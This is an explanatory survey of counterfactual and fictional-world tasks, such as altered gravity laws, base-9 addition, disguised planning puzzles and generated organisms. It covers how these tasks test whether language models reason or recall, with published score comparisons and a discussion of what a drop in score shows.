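# Counterfactual and fictional-world tasks as tests of scientific reasoning without recall

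## What are counterfactual and fictional-world tasks, and why are they used?

Counterfactual and fictional-world tasks are tests of artificial intelligence in which the rules differ from those of the real world. Researchers use them mostly on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of text. A test may state that gravity weakens with distance more slowly than it really does, or it may concern an organism that a computer program has just generated. Researchers use these tasks to find out whether a model can reason about a scientific problem when it cannot have read the answer.

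Ordinary science tests can't show whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it, because the training text includes textbooks, solved exam problems and research papers. A correct answer gets the same mark either way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) argues that accuracy on known physics cannot, even in principle, separate understanding from earlier exposure to similar problems, and that adding more questions does not help. Similarly, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a formula a model reproduces from memory may look exactly like one it inferred from data.

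Recall means producing an answer, formula or solution pattern stored during training. Contamination is narrower and means that the training data contains test items or close relatives of them. A new question rules out contamination but not recall, because a model can still answer it by recalling, for example, the law of gravitation. Huang and colleagues tried to measure recall directly. They gave fourteen models a description of the input and output variables of each scientific problem, but no data, and collected five attempts at the formula from each model. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three attempts had the structure of the best published formula. Of 118 problems from current research, all fourteen models recalled the formula for 11, and no model recalled it for 46. A model may still partly remember a formula that it fails to produce in this test, so the 46 formulas are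 better described as hard to recall than as unknown.

Altering the law of gravity shows how a changed rule can separate reasoning from recall. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Doubling the distance divides the force by 2², or 4. If a test states that the exponent is 1.5 in its fictional world, doubling the distance divides the force by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A model that still answers 4 has used the remembered law. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) includes this same alteration among its tasks.

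The question must have different answers in the real and fictional worlds. Asking whether gravity weakens as bodies move apart doesn't work, because the answer is yes in both. If the tester changes only the constant G, doubling the distance still divides the force by 4, so a model can give the correct ratio from memory. Changing the exponent from 2 to 1.5 makes the correct ratio about 2.8, which a model can't get by recalling the real law. It still relies on memory for what an exponent is and how to compute one, as the change rules out one remembered fact but leaves nearly all its other knowledge usable.

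A counterfactual task keeps a familiar form but changes a fact, rule or convention on which the answer depends. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) formally treat a task as a function from inputs to outputs under a set of background conditions, which they call a world. The default world consists of the conditions behind most examples in ordinary text, and a counterfactual task runs the same function under different conditions. A fictional-world task takes place in an invented system whose entities and rules do not appear in textbooks.

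### Four kinds of task, from near to far

The smallest departure from the real world is a changed convention. Wu and colleagues have models add two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. There, 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89, because each column adds up to nine and carries. They also describe a version of the programming language Python that counts the items of a list from 1 instead of 0. Changing a convention makes the memorized answer to a question wrong, but leaves the procedure (adding column by column and carrying) and every fact about the world the same. Models may also be able to recall the altered convention, since base 8 and base 16 are common in computing, and the programming languages MATLAB and R count from 1. Wu and colleagues say they aim for less common conditions and do not try to guarantee that these are absent from the training text.

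Other tests keep every rule and rename the entities. The standard example is Mystery BlocksWorld, a version of BlocksWorld, the decades-old planning puzzle about moving blocks into a required arrangement. As *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes it, nonsense placeholders replace the names of all the types, predicates, actions and objects. This removes the words' associations, which are the easiest cue for remembering a solution. But the puzzle's structure is unchanged, so a model that recognises it can still use everything it knows about BlocksWorld. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model QwQ-32B, given random strings for names, explicitly recognised BlocksWorld and translated the strings back into the familiar actions. It used about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 under other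 sets of names. The paper's explanation is that the training data included some version of the disguised puzzle. Disguised equations have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues warn that when a tester merely rewrites a known equation in another form, a model may recall the original and ignore the data.

Altering a law or constant goes further, because what the model remembers is now wrong. Zheng and colleagues created 108 altered laws from 12 established laws of physics by changing an operator or a number and adjusting the units of the constant to keep each equation dimensionally consistent. The remembered formula and its numerical consequences no longer apply, but the model can still use other knowledge of physics. With an altered law of gravity, for example, it still knows that masses and distance are the variables that matter and that a power of the distance is a sensible first guess.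 *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that recent interactive tests leave the conceptual part of discovery largely untested, because they typically change the parameters of a textbook law and supply the relevant variables in advance.

Zhang leaves less room for recall by changing both the law and the vocabulary. In one of his worlds, force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed rather than a steady acceleration. He describes what happens there in everyday language, without the terms of modern physics. Huang and colleagues instead account for remaining recall in their scoring. Their hidden laws are new structural variants of published formulas, and a model that recovers only the published base form gets half marks.

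The tasks farthest from the real world generate a whole system. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) generates organisms, each a network of genes that raise or lower one another's activity, together with outside signals and a few observable traits. A model can block, boost or dampen a gene and see how the traits respond. For an organism with 20 genes, it can run up to 31 experiments and must then predict the effect of pairs of interventions it has not tried. The genes have labels such as G001 and their connections are randomly generated, so there are no facts about the organism to remember.

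These tasks keep scientific method and the general look of biology. *Alien Biology*, an undated proposal for tests of this type, would keep the pattern that metabolic processes often run in loops, but discard the real molecules and enzymes. It assumes that models have learned from their training how to isolate a variable or test a hypothesis, and it aims to measure how well they can apply that skill to an unfamiliar system. The invented names may matter less than the random wiring. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), a study that uses the LUCA organisms, cites a comparison over 320 sessions in which using real human gene names instead of invented ones made no difference. This would be expected if the random wiring is what keeps recall from helping, because knowing what a real gene does is no help when its name is assigned to an arbitrary node.

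### Pairs and single worlds, stated and hidden rules

Any of the nearer alterations can be tested with a matched pair of tasks, one ordinary and one altered, which the designer intends to be equally hard apart from the alteration. The performance drop is the ordinary score minus the altered score. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports results for planning problems with and without disguised names. GPT-5 solved 205 of the standard tasks and 152 of the disguised ones, a drop of 53. The older GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard tasks and no disguised ones, a drop of 20. The drop can mislead when reported without both scores, because GPT-4.1's was smaller even though it solved none of the disguised tasks, while GPT-5 still solved about three quarters as many as before.

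The interpretation of a drop in score depends on whether the original and altered versions of a task are equally hard, which is difficult to ensure. They were clearly not equally hard in 78 tasks from *ALIAS* (2026), a study of models that write formal specifications of software. In these tasks, the grader required a particular name that the description did not give. Models could sometimes guess an ordinary name but not the random string that replaced it, and correctness fell from 11.3% to zero. This drop could have happened even if the models had not memorized any test items.

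A stand-alone fictional world has no ordinary version against which to measure a drop in a model's score, so its designers need another comparison. Gogleva and colleagues test simple programs on the same organisms as the models. One predicts the midpoint for every trait and performs no experiments, one adds up the effects of single genes, and one has the true form of the equations from the start. Researchers can then compare a model's score with a low baseline and something like an expert's score, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing familiar facts.

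Tasks also differ in whether the model is told the rule. The gravity question above gave the exponent, so the model only had to deduce the consequence. In law discovery, the rule is hidden and the model must infer it from observations or experiments. Suppose the model can set the masses and the distance in a simulator and read off the force. If doubling the distance cuts the force by a factor of 2.8, or about 2^1.5, the exponent is 1.5. However, several laws can share that exponent. Zheng and colleagues use three altered laws of gravity that do, in which the force depends on m₁m₂, (m₁m₂)² or (m₁ + m₂)². Doubling one of two unit masses multiplies the force by 2, 4 or 2.25 respectively, but a model that varies only the distance cannot tell the laws apart. Discovery therefore requires choosing experiments, which deduction does not, and a poor result can come from that choice as easily as from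 the inference.

### The causal sense of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has an older use in the study of causation, as in "Had the Moon been twice as far away, its pull on the Earth would have been a quarter as strong." That sentence changes a circumstance but keeps the law of gravitation. A counterfactual task can change the law itself, for example by supposing that its exponent is 1.5 instead of 2.

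*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning about changed circumstances. Each of its 1,200 yes-or-no questions lays out a set of causes (X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on to Y), and a typical one then asks whether Y would occur if X had not. The solver has to hold the background conditions fixed, switch X off and apply the same causal rules again. The variables have nonsense names such as "Ziklo", so knowledge of real causes doesn't help, as in renamed-entity tasks. But none of the rules contradicts a familiar one, so a model could get all 1,200 right and still answer 4 to the gravity question.

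Linguists' counterfactual conditionals are closer to altered worlds, because their premise is false in the real world. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave five early language models sentences beginning "If cats were vegetarians" and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as what families would feed them. On the larger set of sentences, GPT-3 gave the word that fit the premise the higher probability 71.3% of the time. When the next sentence began with "In reality", which makes "fish" correct again, that figure fell to 28.0%. It did not fall by as much as ten percentage points for any of the other four models, which seem to have relied mostly on nearby words such as "vegetarians". The models are long out of date, but the control still shows that an answer can fit the altered world even if the model did not reason from the altered premise.

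### Why evaluators of dangerous capabilities are interested

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Many of these evaluations measure knowledge. A common one is WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous biology out of training data, uses WMDP's biology section but warns that the questions measure factual knowledge related to the risk and do not directly measure the capability.

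The gap matters most for a model that lacks a fact but could work it out, because it would fail the knowledge test and might still be able to help. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives some evidence for this possibility. Models trained on scattered clues about an unnamed city could state that it was Paris, and models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that linked them. The models made these inferences through training, not by reasoning step by step about a new problem, so the support is indirect. But the results do show that a model can learn a fact even when explicit statements of it are removed from the training data. An invented task has no answer to recall, so the score depends on what the model can infer from the material it is given.

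Fictional-world tasks are also used because they are safer to publish. Evaluators cannot freely circulate questions whose answers would help an attacker, though they have found partial solutions. The Center for AI Safety explains in *The WMDP Benchmark* that its questions cover information that is correlated with hazardous knowledge, adjacent to it or a component of it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes questions about proxy agents, which are real biological agents with similar properties to the dangerous ones but less potential for harm. Both methods stay close to real biology, so evaluators still have to be careful about what the questions reveal. Questions about invented organisms require much less care. The ethics statement of *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* notes that its organisms convey nothing about real pathways or interventions. However, using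 invented organisms also makes it harder to know what a score implies about real laboratory work.

Publishing a test also risks contamination, because the test can end up in the training text of later models. Using a generator reduces this risk. Gogleva and colleagues generate each organism from a random seed, a difficulty level and a number of genes, so an evaluator who suspects that a model was trained on the published organisms can change the seed and test the model on new ones.

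## How much do scores fall when a familiar task is altered?

In 2023, the best language models often lost a third or more of their score when researchers slightly changed a familiar task. Newer models lose far less on some of these tests, but nobody seems to have repeated the others. The evidence comes from arithmetic, programming, games, school mathematics and planning puzzles, because researchers developed the matched-pair method outside science.

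Li and colleagues' sentences already came in such pairs, with each sentence about vegetarian cats matched to an ordinary one about cats that like meat. On the larger set of sentences, GPT-3 preferred the fitting word in 97.5% of the ordinary cases, 26 percentage points more than in the altered ones. Wu and colleagues then made the same comparison for whole tasks.

### Eleven altered tasks

Wu and colleagues took eleven tasks and changed one condition in each. They tested four models that were current in early 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2 (the largest was not public). They described the altered rule in words and gave no worked examples. For most tasks, they asked every question both with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step."

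A model might fail an altered task because it didn't understand the new rule, so each alteration comes with a simple comprehension check. For base 9, the model must say which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10. For drawings that should come out upside down, the model must also draw a line at the top of the canvas, and the line should end up at the bottom. For chess with the knights and bishops swapped, the model must say where those pieces start.

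The table gives GPT-4's percentage accuracy with the step-by-step instruction, except for writing programs, where the researchers did not vary the instruction. A range covers several alterations of one task.

| Task | Alteration | Ordinary | Altered | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting what a program does | Python counts list items from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
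| Writing a program | Python counts list items from 1 | 87.4 | 68.2 | Same check as above |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95.0–100.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100.0 |
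| Drawing an object with code | Upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87.0–99.0 |
| Fingering guitar chords | One or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100.0 |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | Another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a triple in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

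GPT-4 did worse on the altered version of all eleven tasks. The drop ranged from 6 points for one of the word orders to 89 points for a compass rotated 180 degrees. It passed at least 87% of the checks in the table, so it usually understood the altered rule but could not apply it reliably.

Half of the chess openings are legal, so guessing scores about 50%, and GPT-4's 53.6% means that it had lost nearly all of its ability to judge them. The 19-point drop for writing programs understates the effect of the new rule, because many programs work whether a list starts at 0 or 1. On the 53 problems (out of 164) where the ordinary program gives a wrong result under the new rule, GPT-4 fell 42 points, from 82.5% to 40.5%. The logic test has only 81 questions, so its 16-point drop amounts to 13 questions, whereas the addition test has 1,000 questions for each base.

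The weaker models' scores fell further in arithmetic. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-3.5 went from 99.0% in base 10 to 9.8% in base 9, and Claude from 98.7% to 0.9%. But Claude passed only 47.5% of the comprehension checks for base 9, so it may have scored low partly because it didn't understand the rule. GPT-3.5 had a similar problem with the altered Python, passing 25.9% of the checks, compared with 94.1% for ordinary Python.

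### Common alterations, prompts and worked examples

GPT-4 did better when the altered condition was a fairly common one. It scored 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, which are both common, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, so nearness to the ordinary condition can't explain this order. In the compass task, GPT-4 scored 71.0% when north and south were swapped and no more than 24.0% under any other alteration. Wu and colleagues suggest that it did better on this swap because some plotting software has a vertical axis that points downwards. PaLM-2 scored higher with north and south swapped (95.0%) than with the ordinary compass (84.0%). Among the guitar tunings, GPT-4 scored highest on "drop D", which guitarists often use.

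Scores on other tasks also depended on how close the content was to the ordinary world. The unaltered logic questions include some premises that are false or that nobody could check, such as a claim about what a man named John can cook. Wu and colleagues asked each model which premises were true. Models answered more questions correctly when they had labeled more of the premises true. If the models had judged only whether the conclusion followed, the truth of the premises should have made no difference.

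Step-by-step prompting usually raised GPT-4's scores, but it didn't reliably reduce the drop between the familiar and altered tasks. The drop shrank from 79 points to 39 in the SET game, but grew from 24 to 34 in chess. It also grew from 40 to 49 for predicting what a program does, because the prompting helped more with ordinary Python than with the altered version. In base 8, the prompting lowered GPT-4's score from 82.3% to 60.2%.

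Worked examples helped much more than the step-by-step instruction. After sixteen examples of base-9 addition, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10. The drop from base 10 to base 9 was 77 points with a plain question, 60 with the step-by-step instruction and 12 with sixteen examples. Harder sums lowered the scores. With four-digit numbers and no examples, GPT-4 scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. Drops are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the prompts and difficulty are similar.

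### New names and figures in school mathematics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made a much smaller change. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled in each resulting template in 50 different ways. No rule changes, so the new questions are not strictly counterfactual, but they form matched pairs with the originals. A model that works out each answer should do about equally well on both, because the steps are the same.

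Most of the 25 models did slightly worse on the new versions. For 21 of them, the score on the original questions was above the middle of their range of scores on the 50 new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B but larger for several other small models, including Google's Gemma 2 9B. Scores also varied a lot from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Most of the models were small even for 2024. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that only one non-OpenAI model was of medium size, with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

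Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses to the questions, including some that affect the answer. In a problem about the cost of a phone call, one added clause lowers the price per minute again after 25 minutes, and another gives a discount on large bills. Scores fell as the number of such clauses grew, which is unsurprising because the questions were harder.

Scores fell most when a question included an added clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model did worse on questions of this type, and the score of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65%. The decline was also significant for o1-preview, an early model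 trained to write out long working before it answers. Giving a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the added clause, did not generally restore its score.

Later work has weakened both findings. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the original models again on the new names and figures. They treated the 50 versions of a question as related, because if one version is hard for a model, the others probably are too. With this correction, the change in score was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. They also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. After they allowed for the larger numbers, the change remained significant for only four of those eight models. A drop that is not significant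 may still be real, since there are only 100 original questions to compare against. Because the models were the same as in 2024, these results don't show whether newer models have improved.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 repeat of the test with irrelevant clauses on GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. On the whole set, scores fell by almost as much as in 2024, when GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

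The testers then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check whether each added clause was truly irrelevant, and it approved only 117 clauses. It accepted one about a discount for orders much larger than the one in the question. It rejected one in which officials later confirm that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, because that could change his total. On the questions with approved clauses, scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero for all three models.

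GPT-4o was also tested in the 2024 study, so the drop vanished because of the choice of questions, not because models had improved. The judging is the weak point of the repeat. GPT-5.5 approved 12% of the clauses, Claude Opus approved 36% when it judged them instead, and the two often disagreed about individual cases. But the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either judge.

### Planning puzzles with the words replaced

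Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised block-stacking puzzle, gives English words unusual meanings. In an example from *HyperTree Planning* (2025), "orange block on top of blue block" becomes "object d craves object b", and "province" describes a block with nothing on top of it. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes actions with names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". The model has to work out what each action does from a list of the conditions it requires and the changes it causes.

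According to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, early language models failed almost completely in earlier studies when the puzzle's words were replaced, and some could not solve any of the disguised tasks. A conventional planning program is unaffected because it never uses the meanings of the words.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) measured the effect by replacing names gradually. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model without special training for reasoning, was given the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of them. The versions are unusually well matched, since each task keeps the same shortest solution at every stage. But with only 40 tasks, the small rise at the end is probably noise, and the overall drop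 of 27.5 points is a rough estimate.

For newer models, the best comparison is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. It covers 45 new tasks in each of eight puzzles, 360 in all, and uses random strings instead of the odd English words of Mystery Blocksworld. The tasks are also much harder. Its Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench, a common collection of planning tests for language models. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

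| Model | All puzzles, ordinary names | All puzzles, random names | Blocksworld, ordinary names | Blocksworld, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

The drop has become much smaller in the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with ordinary names and 231 with random ones, a fall of about 6%. The second figure is close to the 234 solved by the best conventional planner in the comparison. Training for reasoning does not guarantee such a small drop. DeepSeek-R1 has had this training, but with random names it solved 41% fewer tasks overall and failed nearly all the Blocksworld tasks it had solved with ordinary names. Gemini 3 Pro solved four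 more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, which shows how much the figures for a single puzzle can vary by chance.

In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Blocksworld and three of the other disguised puzzles from their structure, but it never identified the remaining four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group when the puzzles were disguised. If its high score had depended on recognising the puzzles, the drop should have been larger for the four it did not identify. The tasks were still harder for it without the familiar words, and on some of them its reasoning reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

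### Altered rules on newer models

The tests in planning and school mathematics introduced new names and irrelevant clauses but left the rules of the task as they were, so their smaller drops do not show how newer models cope with an altered rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) did test altered rules, but only on two small models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters. Both had been through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers and that developers also use to produce reasoning models. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% on a comparison set to 41.2% on questions that state a rule contrary to fact, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. These drops of 34 and 28 points are about as large as several of GPT-4's in 2023. They show that reinforcement learning does not remove the problem in small models, but not whether it does in large ones.

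Familiar words can still cause a larger model to make mistakes in logic. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5 on 256 syllogisms, which are short arguments built from statements such as "all Greeks are humans". The model saw each syllogism in four forms, including one with ordinary words and one with long random symbols, and had to decide whether the statements could all be true together. It made mistakes in every form except the one with long random symbols. Random names helped GPT-5 on syllogisms, although they caused it to fail a quarter of its planning tasks.

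No one seems to have repeated Wu and colleagues' eleven tasks on large reasoning-trained models, so the scores for base-9 addition, altered Python and rearranged chess pieces all describe models from early 2023. It would be surprising if a leading model of 2026 still scored only 38.6% in base 9, given that GPT-4 reached 88.4% after sixteen worked examples. It is harder to guess how far scores now drop on tasks where an altered rule affects many steps, such as predicting what a long program does.

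## What does a fall in score prove?

If a model scores lower on a changed version of a familiar task, and the two versions are similarly hard, part of its ordinary score probably came from procedures too closely tied to the familiar version to work outside it. Wu and colleagues draw this conclusion and call the cause overfitting. But a score can also fall for other reasons, and even a drop that comes entirely from recall doesn't directly show how much the model recalled.

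### From a drop to recall

The argument assumes that the two versions require the same reasoning and are equally hard, that the model understood the alteration, and that nothing else differs between the versions, such as the layout of the question or the strictness of the marking. If so, a model that reasoned its way to every answer would score about the same on both. A model that scores lower on the altered version must then have reached some of its correct answers on the ordinary version by a method that doesn't work on the altered one.

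That route may be a learned procedure rather than a memorized answer. A model could have stored most sums of two-digit numbers, since there are only 8,100 pairs. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 still got most of those sums right in base 10 but few of them in base 9. It is much more likely to have learned a way of adding that works only in base 10. Using a stored procedure is still a form of recall, but it is closer to reasoning than recalling a stored answer, because the procedure works on sums the model has never seen.

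Even a small detail, such as the order of the answers, can break the premise that nothing else differs between the ordinary and altered versions. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It was right on all 18 sets of stories when the correct one came first, but on only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. If a tester put the correct story first in the ordinary version and second in the altered one, the order alone would lower the score by 28 percentage points.

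### How much recall a drop implies

Suppose a model answers a share m of the ordinary items from memory, always correctly, and reasons about the rest with a success rate of r. Its ordinary score is m + (1 − m)r. If the alteration makes the memories useless but leaves the reasoning equally hard, its altered score is r, so the drop is m(1 − r).

If a model scores 0.90 on the ordinary version and 0.60 on the altered one, and the versions are equally hard, then r is 0.60. Solving 0.90 = m + (1 − m) × 0.60 gives m = 0.75, so the model recalled the answers to three quarters of the ordinary questions, although its score fell by only 0.30. The share recalled is larger than the drop because reasoning alone would have produced 60% of the recalled answers.

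Suppose the alteration also made the reasoning harder and lowered r from 0.75 to 0.60. The two scores are the same as before, but m is now 0.60. If the model could instead have reasoned out 90% of the ordinary items, m is zero and the whole drop comes from the added difficulty.

The model may also give stored answers to altered items, where they are wrong. If it does this for the same share of items, its altered score is (1 − m)r and the drop equals m, so m is 0.30. The table shows how the same two scores fit all four cases.

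| What happened on the altered version | r, ordinary | r, altered | Share recalled, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard, and the model ignored its stored answers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Somewhat harder | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Much harder | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Equally hard, but the model gave its stored answers | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

We therefore can't determine m from the drop alone. The formula also assumes that the items a model remembers are no easier than the others. If they are easier, as seems likely for common textbook questions, m in the first row would be higher than 0.75.

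The wrong answers can help separate these cases. In the last row, the model gets 40% of the altered items wrong, and three quarters of those wrong answers would have been right in the ordinary version. In the other rows, there is no particular reason for the errors to match the ordinary answers.

### Other explanations and how to test for them

The altered version may need a longer derivation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-9 sums have more digits on average than base-10 sums, and that base 11 requires an extra digit symbol. Testing both bases partly controls for these differences, because base 9 has fewer symbols and base 11 has shorter sums. GPT-4 did worse in both than in base 10. The melody task is harder to defend, because musicians often find a note in the usual key and then shift it to the new one, which adds a step.

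A tester can control for an extra step by measuring it separately. GPT-4 named the right note 64.3% of the time in the usual key. If it could shift a given note correctly 90% of the time, it would complete both steps correctly about 58% of the time, and only a lower score would need another explanation. It scored 44.9% in the new keys. Wu and colleagues add that a model that has to go through the usual key may still be overfitted to it.

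Another possibility is interference, where the model could reason correctly but the familiar answer gets in the way. Sorting the errors helps to check for this. In the question about altered gravity, where the correct answer is 2.8, an answer of 4 points to interference, while an answer of 7 does not. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* sorts GPT-3's answers to puzzles designed to have an obvious wrong answer. GPT-3 gave the obvious answer 80% of the time, the correct one 5% and another wrong answer 15%. With the added sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", the obvious answers fell to 29% and the correct ones rose to 28%, but the other errors rose to 43%, so weak reasoning lay behind the familiar answer more often than good reasoning did.

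A version with meaningless content is a second control for interference, since it has no familiar answer. GPT-5 made no errors on syllogisms with long random symbols, which fits the interference explanation. But a strong prior may not always do harm. Li and colleagues found that their models' preference for the word that fit the false premise was stronger in sentences where their knowledge of the real fact was also stronger.

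Comprehension checks are meant to detect misread instructions, but they have limits. The check for altered Python asks the model to run a very short program, so a model that understood the instructions can still fail because it is bad at running programs. The tester should therefore give the same check in ordinary Python too. Wu and colleagues count passing the ordinary check but failing the altered one as a sign of overfitting in itself. A pass is also limited evidence, because a model may apply a rule correctly once and then lose track of it over ten steps.

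Unfamiliar notation can lower a score even when the rule is the same. The control is to change the notation and nothing else, which Lewis and Mitchell did with digit matrices. These are three-by-three grids of numbers that follow a pattern, with the last cell left blank for the solver to fill in. GPT-4 solved 81.0% of them with digits and 79.2% with other symbols in place of the digits, so notation hardly mattered. (The symbol set left out one type of pattern, in which the digits rise or fall, because symbols have no natural order.)

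When the researchers kept the digits but moved the blank to a random cell, GPT-4's score fell to 47.7%. People scored 71.5% on the original grids, 70.4% with symbols and 77.1% with the blank moved. GPT-4 passed a comprehension check by finding the blank in all nine positions. The position may have mattered so much because filling in the last cell is close to continuing a text, which language models are trained to do. A program had generated the grids, so stored answers are unlikely to explain the drop. It is better evidence of a procedure that works only when the answer comes last.

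Finally, the altered rule may be ambiguous. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string of letters turn into another and must change a new string in the same way. Suppose "a d c b e" becomes "a b c d e". The rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth letters. Applied to "k h i j g", sorting gives "g h i j k" and swapping gives "k j i h g". Both answers are defensible, but the marker accepts only one. To control for this, researchers can have people solve the problems and count how many of the wrong answers follow another valid rule. The ordinary version can be ambiguous too, so ambiguity explains a drop in score only if alternative rules are more common or more tempting in the altered version.

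### The dispute over letter-string analogies

The longest argument over these controls began with a claim that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without being trained to do so. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of analogy problem. One kind used letter strings, and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted those problems. In the simplest type, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e" and the solver must change "i j k l" to "i j k m". Across all the letter-string problems, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.31), an advantage that came mainly from the simplest problems.

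Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be reproducing training data. They shuffled the alphabet and widened the gaps between letters, and GPT-3 did poorly. They tested people only to confirm that the new problems were valid, because they did not regard human scores as evidence about GPT-3's reasoning.

Lewis and Mitchell made the comparison with humans central, first in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) and then in a longer paper that extended it. They created 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols such as punctuation marks. They showed the model the whole alphabet before each problem, even when it was the ordinary one, so the prompts had the same form.

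On the simplest problems, averaged across alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the shuffled alphabets than with the ordinary one, and worst with symbols. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) similarly reports that children and adults easily carried their knowledge over to unfamiliar domains and the models did not.

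GPT-4 usually read the new alphabets correctly. When letters were out of place, it named the next letter correctly almost every time and the preceding letter in 97% of cases. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. When two letters had changed places, it named the preceding letter correctly in only 49% of the affected cases, compared with 87% when twenty letters had moved, perhaps because an almost normal alphabet is easier to mistake for the normal one.

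The human comparison also weakened the original claim. Lewis and Mitchell's participants, recruited online, did better on the simplest problems than the Los Angeles students had. The online participants also generally outscored the GPT models, even with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's scores were close to the original ones, so its lead over people in the original study depended partly on which people took the test.

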